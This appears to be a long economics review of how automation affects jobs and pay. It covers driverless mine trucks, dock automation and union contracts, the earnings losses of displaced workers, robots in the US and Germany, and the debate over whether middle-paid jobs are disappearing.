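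| BHP (Jimblebar mine) | 80% fewer safety incidents involving heavy vehicles |

The extra hours are valuable because the trucks are expensive. If a truck with a driver runs for 6,000 hours a year, 700 more hours per truck would allow nine driverless trucks to do the work of ten with drivers. This supports the argument in *Autonomous Haul System Savings* (2016) that the cost of drivers may have started the trend, but the gains went far beyond the labour saved.

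These are the companies' own averages, and they could overstate the technology's benefits if the driverless trucks worked at better sites. Safety probably improved, since a truck without a driver puts fewer people at risk. But driverless equipment can fail in new ways, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024).

At first, it was also less clear that the trucks paid for themselves. Analysts quoted in World Coal's *Aussie coal producers dabbling further in automation* estimated in 2018 that, in iron ore mining, the cost of equipment cancelled out the savings. They put the cost of converting a truck at about US$500,000, which the wage savings above would repay in about two years. Either the mines had large costs beyond the trucks, or they were saving less labour than the Caterpillar figures imply.

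Mining companies kept adopting driverless trucks anyway. About 20% of Rio Tinto's Pilbara trucks were driverless in early 2018, and more than 90% were by 2026. Roy Hill, a mine in the same region, finished converting all 78 of its trucks in late 2025.

### Did the drivers lose their jobs?

Early forecasts predicted large job losses at mines. People in the industry told McNab and Garcia-Vasquez that large-scale automation might halve the number of operating jobs at a mine and cut its total workforce by 30% to 40%. Bellamy and Pravica predicted a 75% cut at one nickel mine. In 2016 a study described in IISD's *Automation at mines will have significant impact on jobs, tax revenues* modelled cuts of 30%, 50% and 70% and presented them as consistent with other estimates.

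In *Autonomous mining transforming the labour force*, Haslam McKenzie (2023) called automation's net effect on mining jobs "negligible". Mines needed fewer drivers, but output was growing and labour was scarce, so companies usually moved drivers into other roles. Unions were worried at first but responded fairly mildly.

The forecasts and the later finding could both be right, because the forecasts described individual mines and the finding describes the whole industry. Storey (2025), in *Digitalization, the Changing Mobility Equation and Regional Development*, suggests growth may have hidden the job losses. Haslam McKenzie also relies on census figures for mining towns, which could easily miss losses among drivers who live in Perth.

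Companies have published little about how many drivers they redeployed. Fortescue trained about 3,000 people, not all of them former drivers, to work with driverless trucks, including more than 200 as controllers and system specialists. In E&MJ's *Fortescue reaches autonomous milestone*, the company's chief executive described an effort to ensure "no redundancies due to automation". A company can avoid redundancies and still cut driving jobs by not replacing people who leave.

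BHP reported that former heavy-vehicle operators made up more than half of the control team at Jimblebar. That figure doesn't show what happened to most drivers. If a mine had 200 drivers and 40 controllers, and half of the controllers had been drivers, only a tenth of the drivers would have moved to the control room. At BHP's remote centre in Brisbane, fewer than 10% of the staff had transferred from the coal mines. Evans reports that some workers at the Boddington gold mine chose to leave instead of retraining.

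Many of the new jobs are also in a different place. Rio Tinto's operations centre in Perth grew from 400 employees in 2013 to 800 in 2019, although these employees run trains and ports as well as trucks. This suits people who want to live in a city but not those who live near the mines and cannot easily move. At one Australian mine, half of the Indigenous employees had semi-skilled jobs such as truck driving.

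Job losses may become easier to see if output stops growing. In 2018, the Canadian oil sands company Suncor expected its driverless trucks to eliminate 500 driving jobs and create 100 others. In Australia, an industry skills body projects that the number of mine truck drivers will fall by more than 10% by 2028.

### Dockworkers and automated terminals

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts are well paid because of their union contract. In 2024 the top hourly rate was $39, or about $81,000 a year for a 40-hour week. The work ranges from securing containers, which a newcomer can learn fairly quickly, to operating large cranes, which takes longer.

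At a semi-automated terminal, people operate the machines that move containers between the ship and the storage yard, where automatic cranes stack them. At a fully automated terminal, those machines are driverless too. CBS News counted only three fully automated sites in the United States. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, found that all ten of the country's largest container ports use some automation to process or track cargo.

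Port employers say they want technology to increase capacity, not to cut jobs. The United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents them, argues in *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that most ports have no new land and can grow only by packing containers more densely. It cites a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume with modern cranes. The employers chose this example, and demand must also have grown for the terminal to fill the extra capacity.

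The evidence from other ports is mixed. The Accountability Office found that automated equipment at one port worked more slowly than conventional equipment. Caltrans, California's transport department, reports that some terminals became more efficient and added jobs, while others lost jobs and handled less cargo. The results may differ partly because speed and density are different goals. A slow crane that stacks containers tightly can be worth buying where land is scarce, but may be a poor investment elsewhere.

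Other ways of moving more cargo may also be cheaper. Port companies and other groups interviewed for the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023) suggested longer opening hours, better training and investment in inland ports.

Dockworkers' unions and the shipping company Maersk disagree about how automation affected jobs at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. A study commissioned by the West Coast dockworkers' union, described by SupplyChainBrain, found that automation at two terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs. The East Coast union claimed that about 600 jobs were lost. Maersk replied in the Journal of Commerce that the number of dockworkers at the two ports had grown. But its figures counted everyone paid for at least one hour, so they could rise even if total work fell. They also covered both ports, so more cargo at ordinary terminals could have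 offset job losses at automated ones.

### The 2025 dock contract

In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) went on strike for three days. They returned to work after the employers' group, USMX, offered a 62% pay rise over six years, which would take the top rate to $63 an hour. The two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal gives ports more freedom to introduce new technology but requires them to hire workers when they do, and bars full automation. Members approved the contract in February, and USMX's *Master Contract* runs until 30 September 2030.

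The main staffing rule adds one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Even with the added job, a semi-automated crane needs less labour than a conventional one. In New Jersey the new jobs are in crane maintenance, not operation. The Port of Virginia, which had 116 semi-automated cranes, planned to add 36 more.

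The union had earlier said that it would not accept even semi-automation. Its president, Harold Daggett, still described the contract as giving "full protections against automation", according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA members ratify 6 year contract with accommodations for technology*. That is true of full automation but not of semi-automated cranes. The terms may also be less new than either side suggested. The previous contract reportedly already allowed some automated equipment if paid jobs came with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025).

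The pay rise encourages employers to automate, while the staffing rule discourages them. Suppose a semi-automated crane costs $180,000 a year more than a conventional one and replaces three workers, so the break-even wage is $60,000. If the port must add one job, the crane replaces a net two workers, and the break-even wage rises to $90,000. At the old top rate of about $81,000 a year, the port would not buy the crane. At $63 an hour, a worker earns about $131,000 a year, and the crane is worth buying again. The staffing rule may therefore slow automation less as the pay rises take effect.

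### Which of these jobs paid a rent?

Dockworkers are the clearest example of a worker rent. They got a 62% raise after a strike, not because the work had become harder or more dangerous, although inflation will offset some of the raise. Their union also won container royalties, which began as compensation for the work lost when shipping switched to containers.

Employers sometimes automate docks in response to union strength. McNab and Garcia-Vasquez cite a 2007 account of a terminal in Brisbane, where driverless vehicles now carry containers. The system's developers first designed it to deal with low productivity, which the account associates with a highly unionised workforce.

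Much of a Pilbara driver's pay is probably a compensating differential for danger, long shifts and weeks away from home, so the savings from replacing the driver are largely a real gain to society. But the same pay can be a rent for someone who already lives near the mine. Companies have to pay enough to attract people from Perth, and if they pay local drivers the same, those drivers get extra money for remoteness that is little hardship for them. Local Indigenous drivers may therefore lose more from automation than drivers who fly in, especially if there are few other jobs nearby.

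It is harder to tell how much of machinists' pay was a rent, because Boustan and colleagues measured employment and not wages. Part of the pay was a return on training, since learning the whole trade took more than a year. The protection that union members enjoyed suggests they had bargaining power, but it does not show how much that power raised their pay.

Union bargaining delayed automation most clearly on the docks, where the dockworkers' contract rules out full automation until 2030. Congress has helped the dockworkers by limiting a grant programme for zero-emission port equipment to machines that people operate or maintain. In the Pilbara, unions did little to delay driverless trucks. American metalworkers' unions may have protected jobs without delaying the machines.

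Even on the docks, bargaining only partly explains slow automation. Port operators told the Accountability Office that they also consider cost and profitability, and a machine that works more slowly than people may not be worth buying even if the contract allows it. Dockworkers at Los Angeles and Long Beach also have a strong union, yet those ports have fully automated terminals.

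## What becomes of workers whose occupation is automated?

Histories of single trades seldom follow workers after they leave the trade, but economists can now do this using tax and employment records. They find that the average worker in a declining or automated occupation loses only about 2% to 5% of earnings, though some lose far more. Young people who never get into the occupation also bear part of the loss.

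### How an occupation can shrink without layoffs

Employers can cut jobs through layoffs or by not replacing workers who leave. Young people may also stop applying for work that seems to have no future. If 4% of an occupation's workers leave each year and employers hire nobody, the occupation will shrink by about a quarter in seven years without any layoffs.

Many people change occupation whether or not theirs is declining. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed about 877,000 Swedish workers who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985. By 2013 only 29% were still in the same occupation, and the rest had moved to another one or were not working. The share who stayed was about 11 percentage points lower in declining occupations than among similar workers in other occupations.

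When an occupation declines slowly, many existing workers keep their jobs, but employers hire fewer newcomers. A study that follows only existing workers can't show whether the people who would otherwise have been hired found other work that paid as well.

Employers can wait for workers to leave only if they introduce the machines gradually. A telephone company that took only a few minutes to switch an exchange to dialling could not wait for its operators to retire. Edin and colleagues warn that machine learning could replace occupations faster than the technologies they studied.

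### What the average worker loses

Edin and colleagues counted an occupation as declining if its employment in the United States fell by more than 25% between 1984 and 2016. They used American figures because these were more detailed and occupations tend to grow and shrink together in different countries. Employment of typists, telephone operators, welders and butchers fell sharply. In 1985, 13% of Swedish employees worked in occupations that later declined by this measure.

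Between 1986 and 2013, workers in these occupations earned about 5% less and spent about six months less in work than workers of the same age, sex, education, county and starting pay in other occupations. Compared only with people in similar occupations and industries, they lost about 2% of earnings and two months of work. These losses are smaller partly because the narrower comparison involves milder declines. Even so, the lost earnings add up to one to two years of a worker's starting pay.

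Not all of these occupations declined because of automation. When the researchers looked only at occupations that a specific technology could replace, the estimated losses ranged from about 1% to 7%, depending on how they identified the technology. Sweden spends heavily on retraining, which may have kept losses down, although the same team estimated similarly modest losses in the United States, with less precision.

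*What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) studied Dutch firms that suddenly spent much more than usual on automation, such as warehouse systems or self-service checkouts. Over the following five years, existing workers lost a total of 9% of one year's pay, or a little under 2% of what they would normally have earned in that time, mainly because they worked fewer days.

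Bessen and colleagues compared workers at automating firms with similar workers at firms that automated at least five years later. All of the workers had been with their employer for at least three years. In the 2020 draft of the study, the researchers found that employment at automating firms grew about two percentage points a year faster than at other firms, so a comparison with firms that never automated could have hidden the harm to workers.

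In the fifth year, 12.5% of the remaining workers at the automating firms left, compared with 8.8% in the other group. Daily pay did not clearly fall for those who had work. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings. Spending on computers caused no similar losses, perhaps because a firm can buy new computers without transferring any tasks to them.

The 2020 data did not record occupations, so the average includes managers and others whose tasks the firm had not automated. Such an average can conceal large differences between occupations. In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, Humlum (2019) found that Danish firms adopting robots expanded output, laid off production workers and hired technical staff. Robots raised average real wages by just under 1% but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by roughly 6%. A Dutch study by Acemoglu and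 coauthors also found that robots reduced earnings and employment among the blue-collar workers they could replace, while other workers gained.

### Measuring losses with American patents

For the United States, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of important patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They treated an invention as labour-saving if its patent resembled an occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting (making workers more productive) if its patent resembled the nonroutine tasks. Patents for automated payment at car parks, for example, matched the routine tasks of parking attendants, while a system for estimating construction costs matched the nonroutine tasks of architects.

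The researchers then followed workers' earnings in social security records. Moving from the median to the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-saving inventions reduced earnings by 2.2% to 2.9% over the next five years. For comparison, average five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points during the Great Recession.

These estimates cover only the direct harm to workers whose tasks resembled the inventions. Industries with more inventions also became more productive, which raised the earnings of all their workers, including those directly harmed. The patents show when a technology became available, not when a particular employer adopted it.

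Kogan and colleagues found no sign that labour-saving inventions followed rises in workers' pay. This seems to conflict with Hémous and colleagues' finding that higher wages for low-skilled workers lead to more automation patents. Kogan and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they studied a wider range of technologies and because American wages are more flexible than European ones.

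### Robots in the United States and Germany

Studies of individual workers can miss effects on the wider area, such as fewer vacancies for school-leavers or fewer customers in local shops. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local areas in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They used each area's mix of industries to predict how many robots it would receive, as in the research on CNC tools. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

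The German results were very different. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used a similar method and found that new service jobs fully offset the losses in manufacturing. An earlier version, *German Robots*, estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, but existing workers became more likely to stay with their employer, and many took on new tasks in the same plant. Most of the harm fell on young people entering the labour market.

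Because firms hired fewer newcomers, manufacturing jobs could disappear even as existing workers became more secure. Fewer young people chose vocational training and more went to university, according to *Arbeitsmärkte in Zeiten von Robotertechnik*, a summary of the German study.

German institutions probably help explain why existing workers fared better. Works councils and dismissal rules usually make layoffs harder than in the United States, so a firm has more reason to retrain a welder than to replace one. Thorough vocational training may also make it easier to move a worker to another task. But neither the American nor the German study tests these explanations directly, and Germany's strong exports and its own robot industry may also have helped.

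*German Robots* reports that workers who stayed with their employers accepted lower wages, with the losses mainly among medium-skilled machine operators. The paper's later version presents the new jobs as better than the old ones, so it is unclear how much pay these workers gave up. If they did accept less to keep their jobs, worker rents may be more flexible than Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their theory of why firms target well-paid jobs.

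Automation can hurt young people in the United States too. The Century Foundation estimated that, among young, less educated workers in Midwestern manufacturing, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share in work by 3.5 percentage points and wages by 4% to 5%, with Black men and women affected most. These effects are much larger than the national average, but they concern a small group in a region with many factories.

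Across Europe, robots slightly reduced the rate at which people left or lost jobs, according to *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022). The benefits were larger in countries with low or average labour costs, possibly because firms there used robots more to expand production and less to save on wages. Existing workers also avoid losses in Germany, where labour costs are high, so low labour costs cannot be the only reason.

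### Why pay can rise as jobs disappear

When a machine takes over part of a job, the effect on pay depends on which part. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect depends on how much expertise the remaining tasks require.

When automation removes an occupation's simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise. Fewer people can do it, so pay rises but employment falls. When automation removes the expert tasks instead, the remaining work is easier to learn, so more people enter the occupation and pay falls. Autor and Thompson find both patterns in American data. Accounting clerks mainly lost simple tasks, and their pay rose as their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost more of their expert tasks, and their pay fell as their numbers rose.

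The table shows what the theory predicts for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks, based on lecture slides from MIT (2026).

| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Expertise in remaining tasks | Employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks | Up | Down | Up | Flat or down |
| Simple tasks | Up | Up | Flat or down | Up |

A machine operator might earn $58,000 in a job that takes nine months to learn. Loading and packing take three weeks to learn, and the rest of the training covers setting up the machine and diagnosing faults. If software takes over the set-up and diagnosis, a newcomer can be useful after three weeks. People who earn $43,000 in other packing jobs will apply, and an operator who keeps the job may see their pay fall towards that level, a loss of up to $15,000 a year.

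If a robot does the loading and packing instead, each operator can look after several machines, so the firm needs fewer operators. Those who are good at set-up and diagnosis become more valuable, while those who can only load and pack have to leave.

Autor and Thompson's theory is most useful when a job pays well because few people can do it. If the operator's high wage comes from a union contract, more applicants may not lower it immediately, but they could weaken the union later by making strikers easier to replace. If the extra pay compensates for night shifts, it should last as long as the night shifts do, even if the work becomes easier to learn.

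Average pay can also rise because lower-paid workers leave. Suppose five operators earn $50,000 and five earn $60,000, so the average is $55,000. If the five lower-paid operators lose their jobs, the average rises to $60,000, although nobody has received a raise. This happens in real data too. Kogan and colleagues estimate that average pay in occupations exposed to labour-saving inventions fell by only about 0.4% over five years, while workers who had been in those occupations lost at least 2.2%.

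An occupation's average pay is therefore a poor guide to what happened to its original workers. Autor and Thompson's results describe occupations, so they cannot show whether displaced accounting clerks shared in the higher pay.

### Which workers lose most?

The studies disagree about which workers lose most, partly because they look at different kinds of technology and different groups.

| Study | Losses by age | Losses by earlier pay |
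|---|---|---|
| Edin and colleagues | Similar for people in their late twenties and their forties | Largest for the lowest-paid third of each occupation, at 8–11% of earnings |
| Bessen and colleagues | Larger for older workers | Somewhat larger for people paid less than others of their age, in the 2020 draft |
| Kogan and colleagues (labour-saving inventions) | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
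| Kogan and colleagues (labour-augmenting inventions) | Larger for older workers | Largest for the best-paid in each occupation |
| Dauth and colleagues | Mostly young people entering work | Not the main comparison |

One might expect the best-paid workers in a declining occupation to lose most. Edin and colleagues give the example of typists who become cashiers. The worst typists would probably be poor cashiers too, since otherwise they would already have chosen that job, but their pay is already low, so it can't fall much. The best typists have more to lose, because few of them will also be outstanding cashiers.

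The Swedish data show the opposite. Edin and colleagues explain this by accounting for the time it takes to find a new job. A good typist who would also make a good cashier can move quickly, while a typist with little ability in either job may search for months. Losing a job therefore costs people at the bottom of an occupation more, even though they earned less to begin with.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found larger losses among better-paid workers, but they ranked workers within groups of similar age, education and background. A factory operator could be among the best-paid people in such a group and still be one of the lowest-paid operators in the factory. Both results can be true if automation removes the wage premium for an entire occupation and the weakest workers in that occupation take longest to find new jobs.

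Highly paid workers can lose more from a new technology when their skills are tied to an older one. When labour-augmenting inventions arrived, the best-paid 5% of workers in an occupation lost about 4.6% of their earnings, while those paid below the median lost almost nothing. People entering the occupation gained, probably because they had learned the new methods. The losses were mainly among white-collar workers. Labour-saving inventions matter more for routine semi-skilled work, and Kogan and colleagues found no clear link between workers' relative pay and the size of their losses from these inventions.

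In *Automatic Reaction*, an early version of the Dutch study, Bessen, Goos and colleagues also found larger losses among people who had spent longer at the firm. The 2020 draft found no average loss among people with less than three years' service. The difference may arise because long-serving workers know a lot about their firm's equipment that is of little use elsewhere. But firms may also have hired some of the newer workers because they were suited to the new technology.

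Older workers have less time to benefit from retraining, and some retire early. In the 2020 draft, workers at Dutch firms were 0.3 percentage points more likely to be in early retirement after automation, against a usual rate of about 1.7%. In Sweden, early retirement accounted for about half of the lost working time among people who were 37 to 48 in 1985. Those who were 49 to 60 that year lost less working time, probably because many retired before their occupations had declined much.

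The workers most at risk are therefore probably older, long-serving ones who were already among the lower earners in the occupation. The published Dutch study also found larger losses among people with mid-level education, which many semi-skilled workers have, and among those at small firms, where there may be fewer other jobs to move to.

### How an average can hide severe losses

Suppose 100 workers each earn $50,000 and automation reduces their pay by 2% on average. They lose $100,000 in total. Each might lose $1,000, or four might lose $25,000 each while the other 96 lose nothing.

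The American evidence is closer to the second case. Among workers highly exposed to labour-saving inventions, about one additional worker in every hundred left an employer and suffered a severe fall in earnings. These workers earned roughly 60% less over the next five years than they had before, and their losses account for about half of the average effect. Kogan and colleagues could not tell directly who had left involuntarily, so they counted only people who changed employer and had unusually poor earnings growth. The large losses are therefore partly a result of the definition, but the findings still show how a few bad outcomes can produce a modest average.

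Averages also combine very different employers. *Automation Worker Dynamics in MNEs and domestic firms* examines Dutch multinationals separately. By the fourth year after automation, 24% of their existing workers had left, in addition to the roughly one third who would have left anyway. Some will have found good jobs elsewhere, so this figure measures disruption better than hardship.

In Sweden, the lowest-paid third of workers in declining occupations lost between 1.2 and 1.4 years of employment over 28 years. Registered unemployment and government retraining account for only about a fifth of the 1.2 years. The rest may include time that workers spent looking for work without benefits, in training they paid for themselves, or no longer looking for work. Unemployment figures would therefore leave out much of the lost employment.

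## Has automation reduced the share of middle-paid jobs?

Middle-paid occupations have lost employment share in the United States, Britain and much of western Europe, and automation is probably one of the main reasons. Employment polarisation also requires low-paid jobs to gain share, and the evidence for that is less clear. Low-paid jobs clearly gained share in the United States for only about ten years, and researchers disagree about whether they did in Europe.

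### How economists measure polarisation

Researchers usually rank occupations by their average pay in a starting year, divide them into groups and measure how each group's share of employment changes. In *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, Goos and Manning (2004) ranked about 370 British occupations by median pay in 1979 and sorted them into ten groups, each with a tenth of all workers. The lowest-paid group included bar staff, waiters and shop assistants. If every occupation had grown at the same rate, each group would still have had a tenth of workers in 1999.

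Researchers keep the ranking fixed so that changes in pay don't look like changes in jobs. If they ranked occupations again each year, an occupation that got a large pay rise would move into a higher group, and that group would seem to have gained jobs. The year chosen for the ranking makes little difference in most of Goos and Manning's tests, because the ranking changes slowly.

A bigger weakness is that the method gives everyone in an occupation the same rank. A chef at an expensive hotel and a chef at a roadside café count as equally well paid.

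### Evidence from Britain, the United States and Europe

In Britain, the two highest-paid groups of jobs grew strongly between 1979 and 1999, the lowest-paid group grew a little, and the share of jobs in the middle fell. Goos and Manning found the same pattern when they counted hours instead of workers, and when they looked only at men. The pattern was weaker for women.

They also tried to allow for pay differences within occupations. They assumed each occupation kept its 1976 mix of well-paid and badly paid workers, then calculated how the growth and decline of occupations up to 1995 would have changed the number of jobs at each pay level. In this calculation, jobs increased below the 11th percentile and above the 86th, and decreased in between.

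The table shows some of the occupations behind these results.

| Occupation in Britain | Pay in 1979, as a share of the overall median | Workers in 1979 | Workers in 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 164% | 34,000 | 172,000 | +405% |
| Grinding machine setters and operators | 117% | 56,000 | 8,000 | −86% |
| Compositors and print preparers | 112% | 49,000 | 12,000 | −75% |
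| Care assistants | 77% | 104,000 | 539,000 | +419% |
| Cleaners | 70% | 855,000 | 649,000 | −24% |
| Sales assistants | 64% | 954,000 | 1,321,000 | +38% |

Most of these changes fit the theory that machines replace people in routine tasks, but the number of cleaners fell by about 205,000 even though cleaning is hard to reduce to written rules. The number of kitchen porters and hairdressers also fell, by about a fifth. Low-paid work grew overall because the gains in care, shop and bar jobs outnumbered these losses.

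According to figures described by Siu and Jaimovich, the lowest-paid occupations in the United States and those above roughly the 60th percentile of pay increased their share of jobs between 1980 and 2005. The occupations that lost share were therefore mostly in the lower and middle parts of the pay scale, which include many semi-skilled jobs.

Those figures come from a 2013 study by David Autor and David Dorn, who also compared local labour markets. Areas that had specialised in routine work adopted more information technology, and more of their less educated workers moved into service jobs such as cleaning, catering and personal care. This comparison is stronger evidence than the national trend, because a change that affected the whole country equally could not explain why some areas polarised more than others.

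Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, found that, on average across 16 western European countries, hours worked in the lowest-paid and highest-paid occupations grew relative to those in middle-paid occupations between 1993 and 2010. They sorted 21 broad occupations into the four lowest-paid, nine middle-paid and eight highest-paid. The gaps with the middle group widened fairly steadily, so a recession at the start or end of the period cannot explain them.

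### Did routine work decline because of machines or offshoring?

To link polarisation to automation, researchers must first show that routine work is concentrated in the middle of the pay scale. Goos and Manning showed this using American data on the tasks in each occupation. The table shows the percentage of workers in each third of the pay scale whose jobs required more of a given type of task than average.

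| Type of task | Lowest-paid third | Middle third | Highest-paid third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive, such as bookkeeping | 37% | 63% | 43% |
| Routine manual | 28% | 58% | 35% |
| Nonroutine manual | 49% | 33% | 31% |
| Nonroutine cognitive | 17% | 48% | 88% |

Routine work is most common in middle-paid jobs, but more than a third of the lowest-paid workers had jobs with an above-average amount of routine cognitive work. If machines replaced all routine work equally, many low-paid jobs would disappear too.

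For Europe, Goos and colleagues gave each occupation a single score:

routine intensity = log(routine) − log(abstract) − log(manual)

Here each term is the occupation's rating for that type of task. Suppose a clerk's job rates 6 for routine tasks, 3 for abstract tasks and 1 for manual tasks. Its score is the natural log of 6 ÷ (3 × 1), or about 0.7. A manager with ratings of 3, 6 and 1 scores −0.7, and a waiter with ratings of 2, 2 and 4 scores −1.4. The clerk scores higher than both the manager, who is at the top of the pay scale, and the waiter, who is at the bottom.

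Offshoring, in which firms move work to other countries, could produce a similar pattern. Explicit rules make a task easier to program into a machine, but also easier to explain to a supplier abroad. Goos and colleagues therefore used a separate score for how easily firms could move each occupation's work abroad. They checked this score against news reports of 415 cases in which European companies had offshored work. Plant operators and office clerks came up more often than most occupations, while drivers rarely did.

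The two scores overlap only partly, with a correlation of 0.46. Drivers, for example, are middle-paid but hard to offshore. In a 2011 version of the study, Goos and colleagues concluded that the decline of routine work was the most important cause of the changes in employment, that offshoring played a smaller part, and that changes in how countries set wages mattered little. They also found that shifts in demand for products softened the effects of both technology and offshoring, which resembles the productivity effect.

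These studies show that routine occupations declined more than others with similar exposure to offshoring. Automation is the most obvious reason, but the studies do not document firms replacing particular workers with machines. Research on individual technologies provides more direct evidence. For instance, American industries that relied on computer-controlled machine tools lost production workers.

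### Was it the shift from manufacturing to services?

Polarisation may have begun before computers were common. In a 2018 study, Zsófia Bárány and Christian Siegel traced it to the 1950s in the United States. They attributed it to jobs moving from manufacturing, which employed many middle-paid people, to services, which employed more people at the two ends of the pay scale.

In their explanation, manufacturing loses jobs because its productivity grows faster than that of services. Suppose 50 people make goods and 50 provide services, and customers always want the two in the same proportions. If workers making goods become twice as productive, about 33 people can make enough goods to match the services that the other 67 provide. Manufacturing loses about 17 jobs even though it produces a third more.

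Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) report in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* that the share of Americans in blue-collar jobs fell by roughly four percentage points a decade, from about 40% in 1960 to 20% in 2010. Personal computers cannot have caused the first part of this decline.

Goos and Manning split the change in each broad occupation's share of British employment into two parts to show how much of it came from industries growing or shrinking. The first part is change within industries, as when an insurance company employs fewer clerks relative to its other staff. The second is the movement of jobs between industries, as when factories close and hotels open.

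| Occupation in Britain, 1979–1999 | Change in employment share (percentage points) | Within industries | Between industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and administrators | +5.6 | +5.3 | +0.3 |
| Craft workers | −7.9 | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| Plant and machine operators | −5.2 | −1.4 | −3.8 |
| Clerks and secretaries | −2.1 | −5.4 | +3.3 |
| Personal and protective services | +3.5 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Other manual jobs, mostly low-paid | −3.4 | −3.6 | +0.2 |

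Almost two thirds of the fall in the combined employment share of craft workers and machine operators came from the shrinking of the industries that employed them. The clerical share, by contrast, fell substantially within industries, as one would expect if office computers were replacing clerks, but the growth of office-based industries offset much of this fall. A second survey, of employers, shows a smaller fall within industries, of 1.9 points, and a small overall rise in clerical work.

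Automation can itself cause jobs to shift between industries. If machines make factories more productive and sales don't grow enough, manufacturing as a whole sheds workers, and those losses would appear in the table as a change between industries. But manufacturing can also shrink because of imports, or because customers spend more of their income on services as they get richer.

Automation also began long before computers. Deming and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which David Autor and coauthors compared patents with occupations. Between 1940 and 1980, production workers were highly exposed to inventions that automated tasks, while office clerks were more exposed to inventions that made them more productive. Production jobs lost employment share in those years, and clerical jobs gained it. The early start of polarisation is therefore a good argument against computers as the only explanation,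 but a weaker argument against automation in general.

### New technology can also increase demand for middling skills

Combemale, Whitefoot and colleagues show in *Not all Technological Change is Equal* that automation and consolidation can have opposite effects in the same factory. Consolidation means combining separate parts into one, and in lasers it can reduce 20 parts to three. The researchers collected data on 481 production steps at four firms that make optoelectronic devices, which use light and electronics to send and receive information. The firms' products did the same job, but the firms differed in how much they had automated their factories and how far their engineers had consolidated parts.

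The researchers recorded how much dexterity, close vision and skill in controlling equipment each step required of an operator. They then used an engineering model of the production process to calculate what skills the factories would need with more or less of each technology.

Automation removed many steps that required low or medium skill, and the steps that remained for people tended to require either low or high skill. Consolidation, which combines separate parts into one, had the opposite effect. When the parts are separate, a firm can give the easy steps to one operator and the difficult steps to another. Consolidation merges some of those steps into a single indivisible task. That task requires medium skill, and mistakes in it are more expensive. Tesla's single underbody casting is a similar change, although its effect on skills may differ.

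A factory that adopted both technologies at once might see little overall change in the skills it needed, even though each had a large effect. National statistics would not show either effect, because they count all of these workers as operators. The results measure skill rather than pay and cover only one industry, but they are a reason not to treat every new production technology as automation.

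### Did low-paid jobs really grow?

The share of middle-paid jobs in the United States has been falling for a long time. The table shows how the shares of high-paid and middle-paid occupations changed in each period from 1973 to 2007, as measured by Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013). The last column, for low-paid service occupations, is calculated from the other two, since the changes must add up to zero.

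| Period | High-paid (percentage points a year) | Middle-paid | Low-paid services (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1979 | +0.40 | −0.34 | −0.06 |
| 1979–1989 | +0.51 | −0.58 | +0.07 |
| 1989–2000 | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| 2000–2007 | +0.27 | −0.46 | +0.19 |

Middle-paid occupations lost about 16 percentage points of employment over these 34 years. Until 2000, nearly all of that went to high-paid occupations.

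Using annual survey data, Hunt and Nunn (2019) reached a similar conclusion about low-paid jobs in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?* They argue that the growth in these jobs that other researchers had found in the 1990s came from the Census Bureau changing its definitions of occupations in 2000. For 2000 to 2002, the survey classified the same people under both the old and new definitions, and the new ones put more of them in low-paid occupations. Comparing 1990 with 2000 without correcting for this would count the change in definitions as job growth.

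After correcting for it, Hunt and Nunn found no clear trend in the share of the lowest-paid occupations until about 2002. It then rose until about 2012 and later lost most of that gain. These figures leave out health and nursing aides, who were on the borderline of the lowest-paid tenth and whose numbers grew quickly, partly because the population was ageing. Including them makes the later fall smaller.

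Hunt and Nunn conclude that this growth came too late for computers and automation to have caused it, since both had been spreading for decades. This seriously weakens the claim that automation pushed large numbers of people into low-paid jobs before 2000. It is less of a problem for the claim that automation reduced the share of middle-paid jobs, because that share had been falling throughout.

Rising education may also have hidden a move into low-paid work among workers without degrees, as Autor argued in 2019. Suppose 60 of every 100 workers have no degree, and 15% of them, or nine people, have low-paid jobs. A generation later, 40 have no degree, and 20% of them, or eight people, have low-paid jobs. The low-paid share has fallen slightly, even though a worker without a degree is now more likely to have a low-paid job.

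Hunt and Nunn confirm that low-paid occupations employed a growing share of Americans without degrees. They accept that rising education could therefore have masked polarisation, but consider this difficult to test. For semi-skilled workers who lose their jobs, the trend among people without degrees is more relevant than the national average, because most of these workers cannot easily move into professional work.

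European researchers have a similar dispute. Sociologists have found that high-paid occupations grew in all rich countries but low-paid occupations lost share in some, a pattern they call occupational upgrading. Daniel Oesch and Giorgio Piccitto (2019) studied Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain between 1992 and 2015. They ranked jobs by education, prestige and job satisfaction as well as pay, and concluded that upgrading described the changes better than polarisation did.

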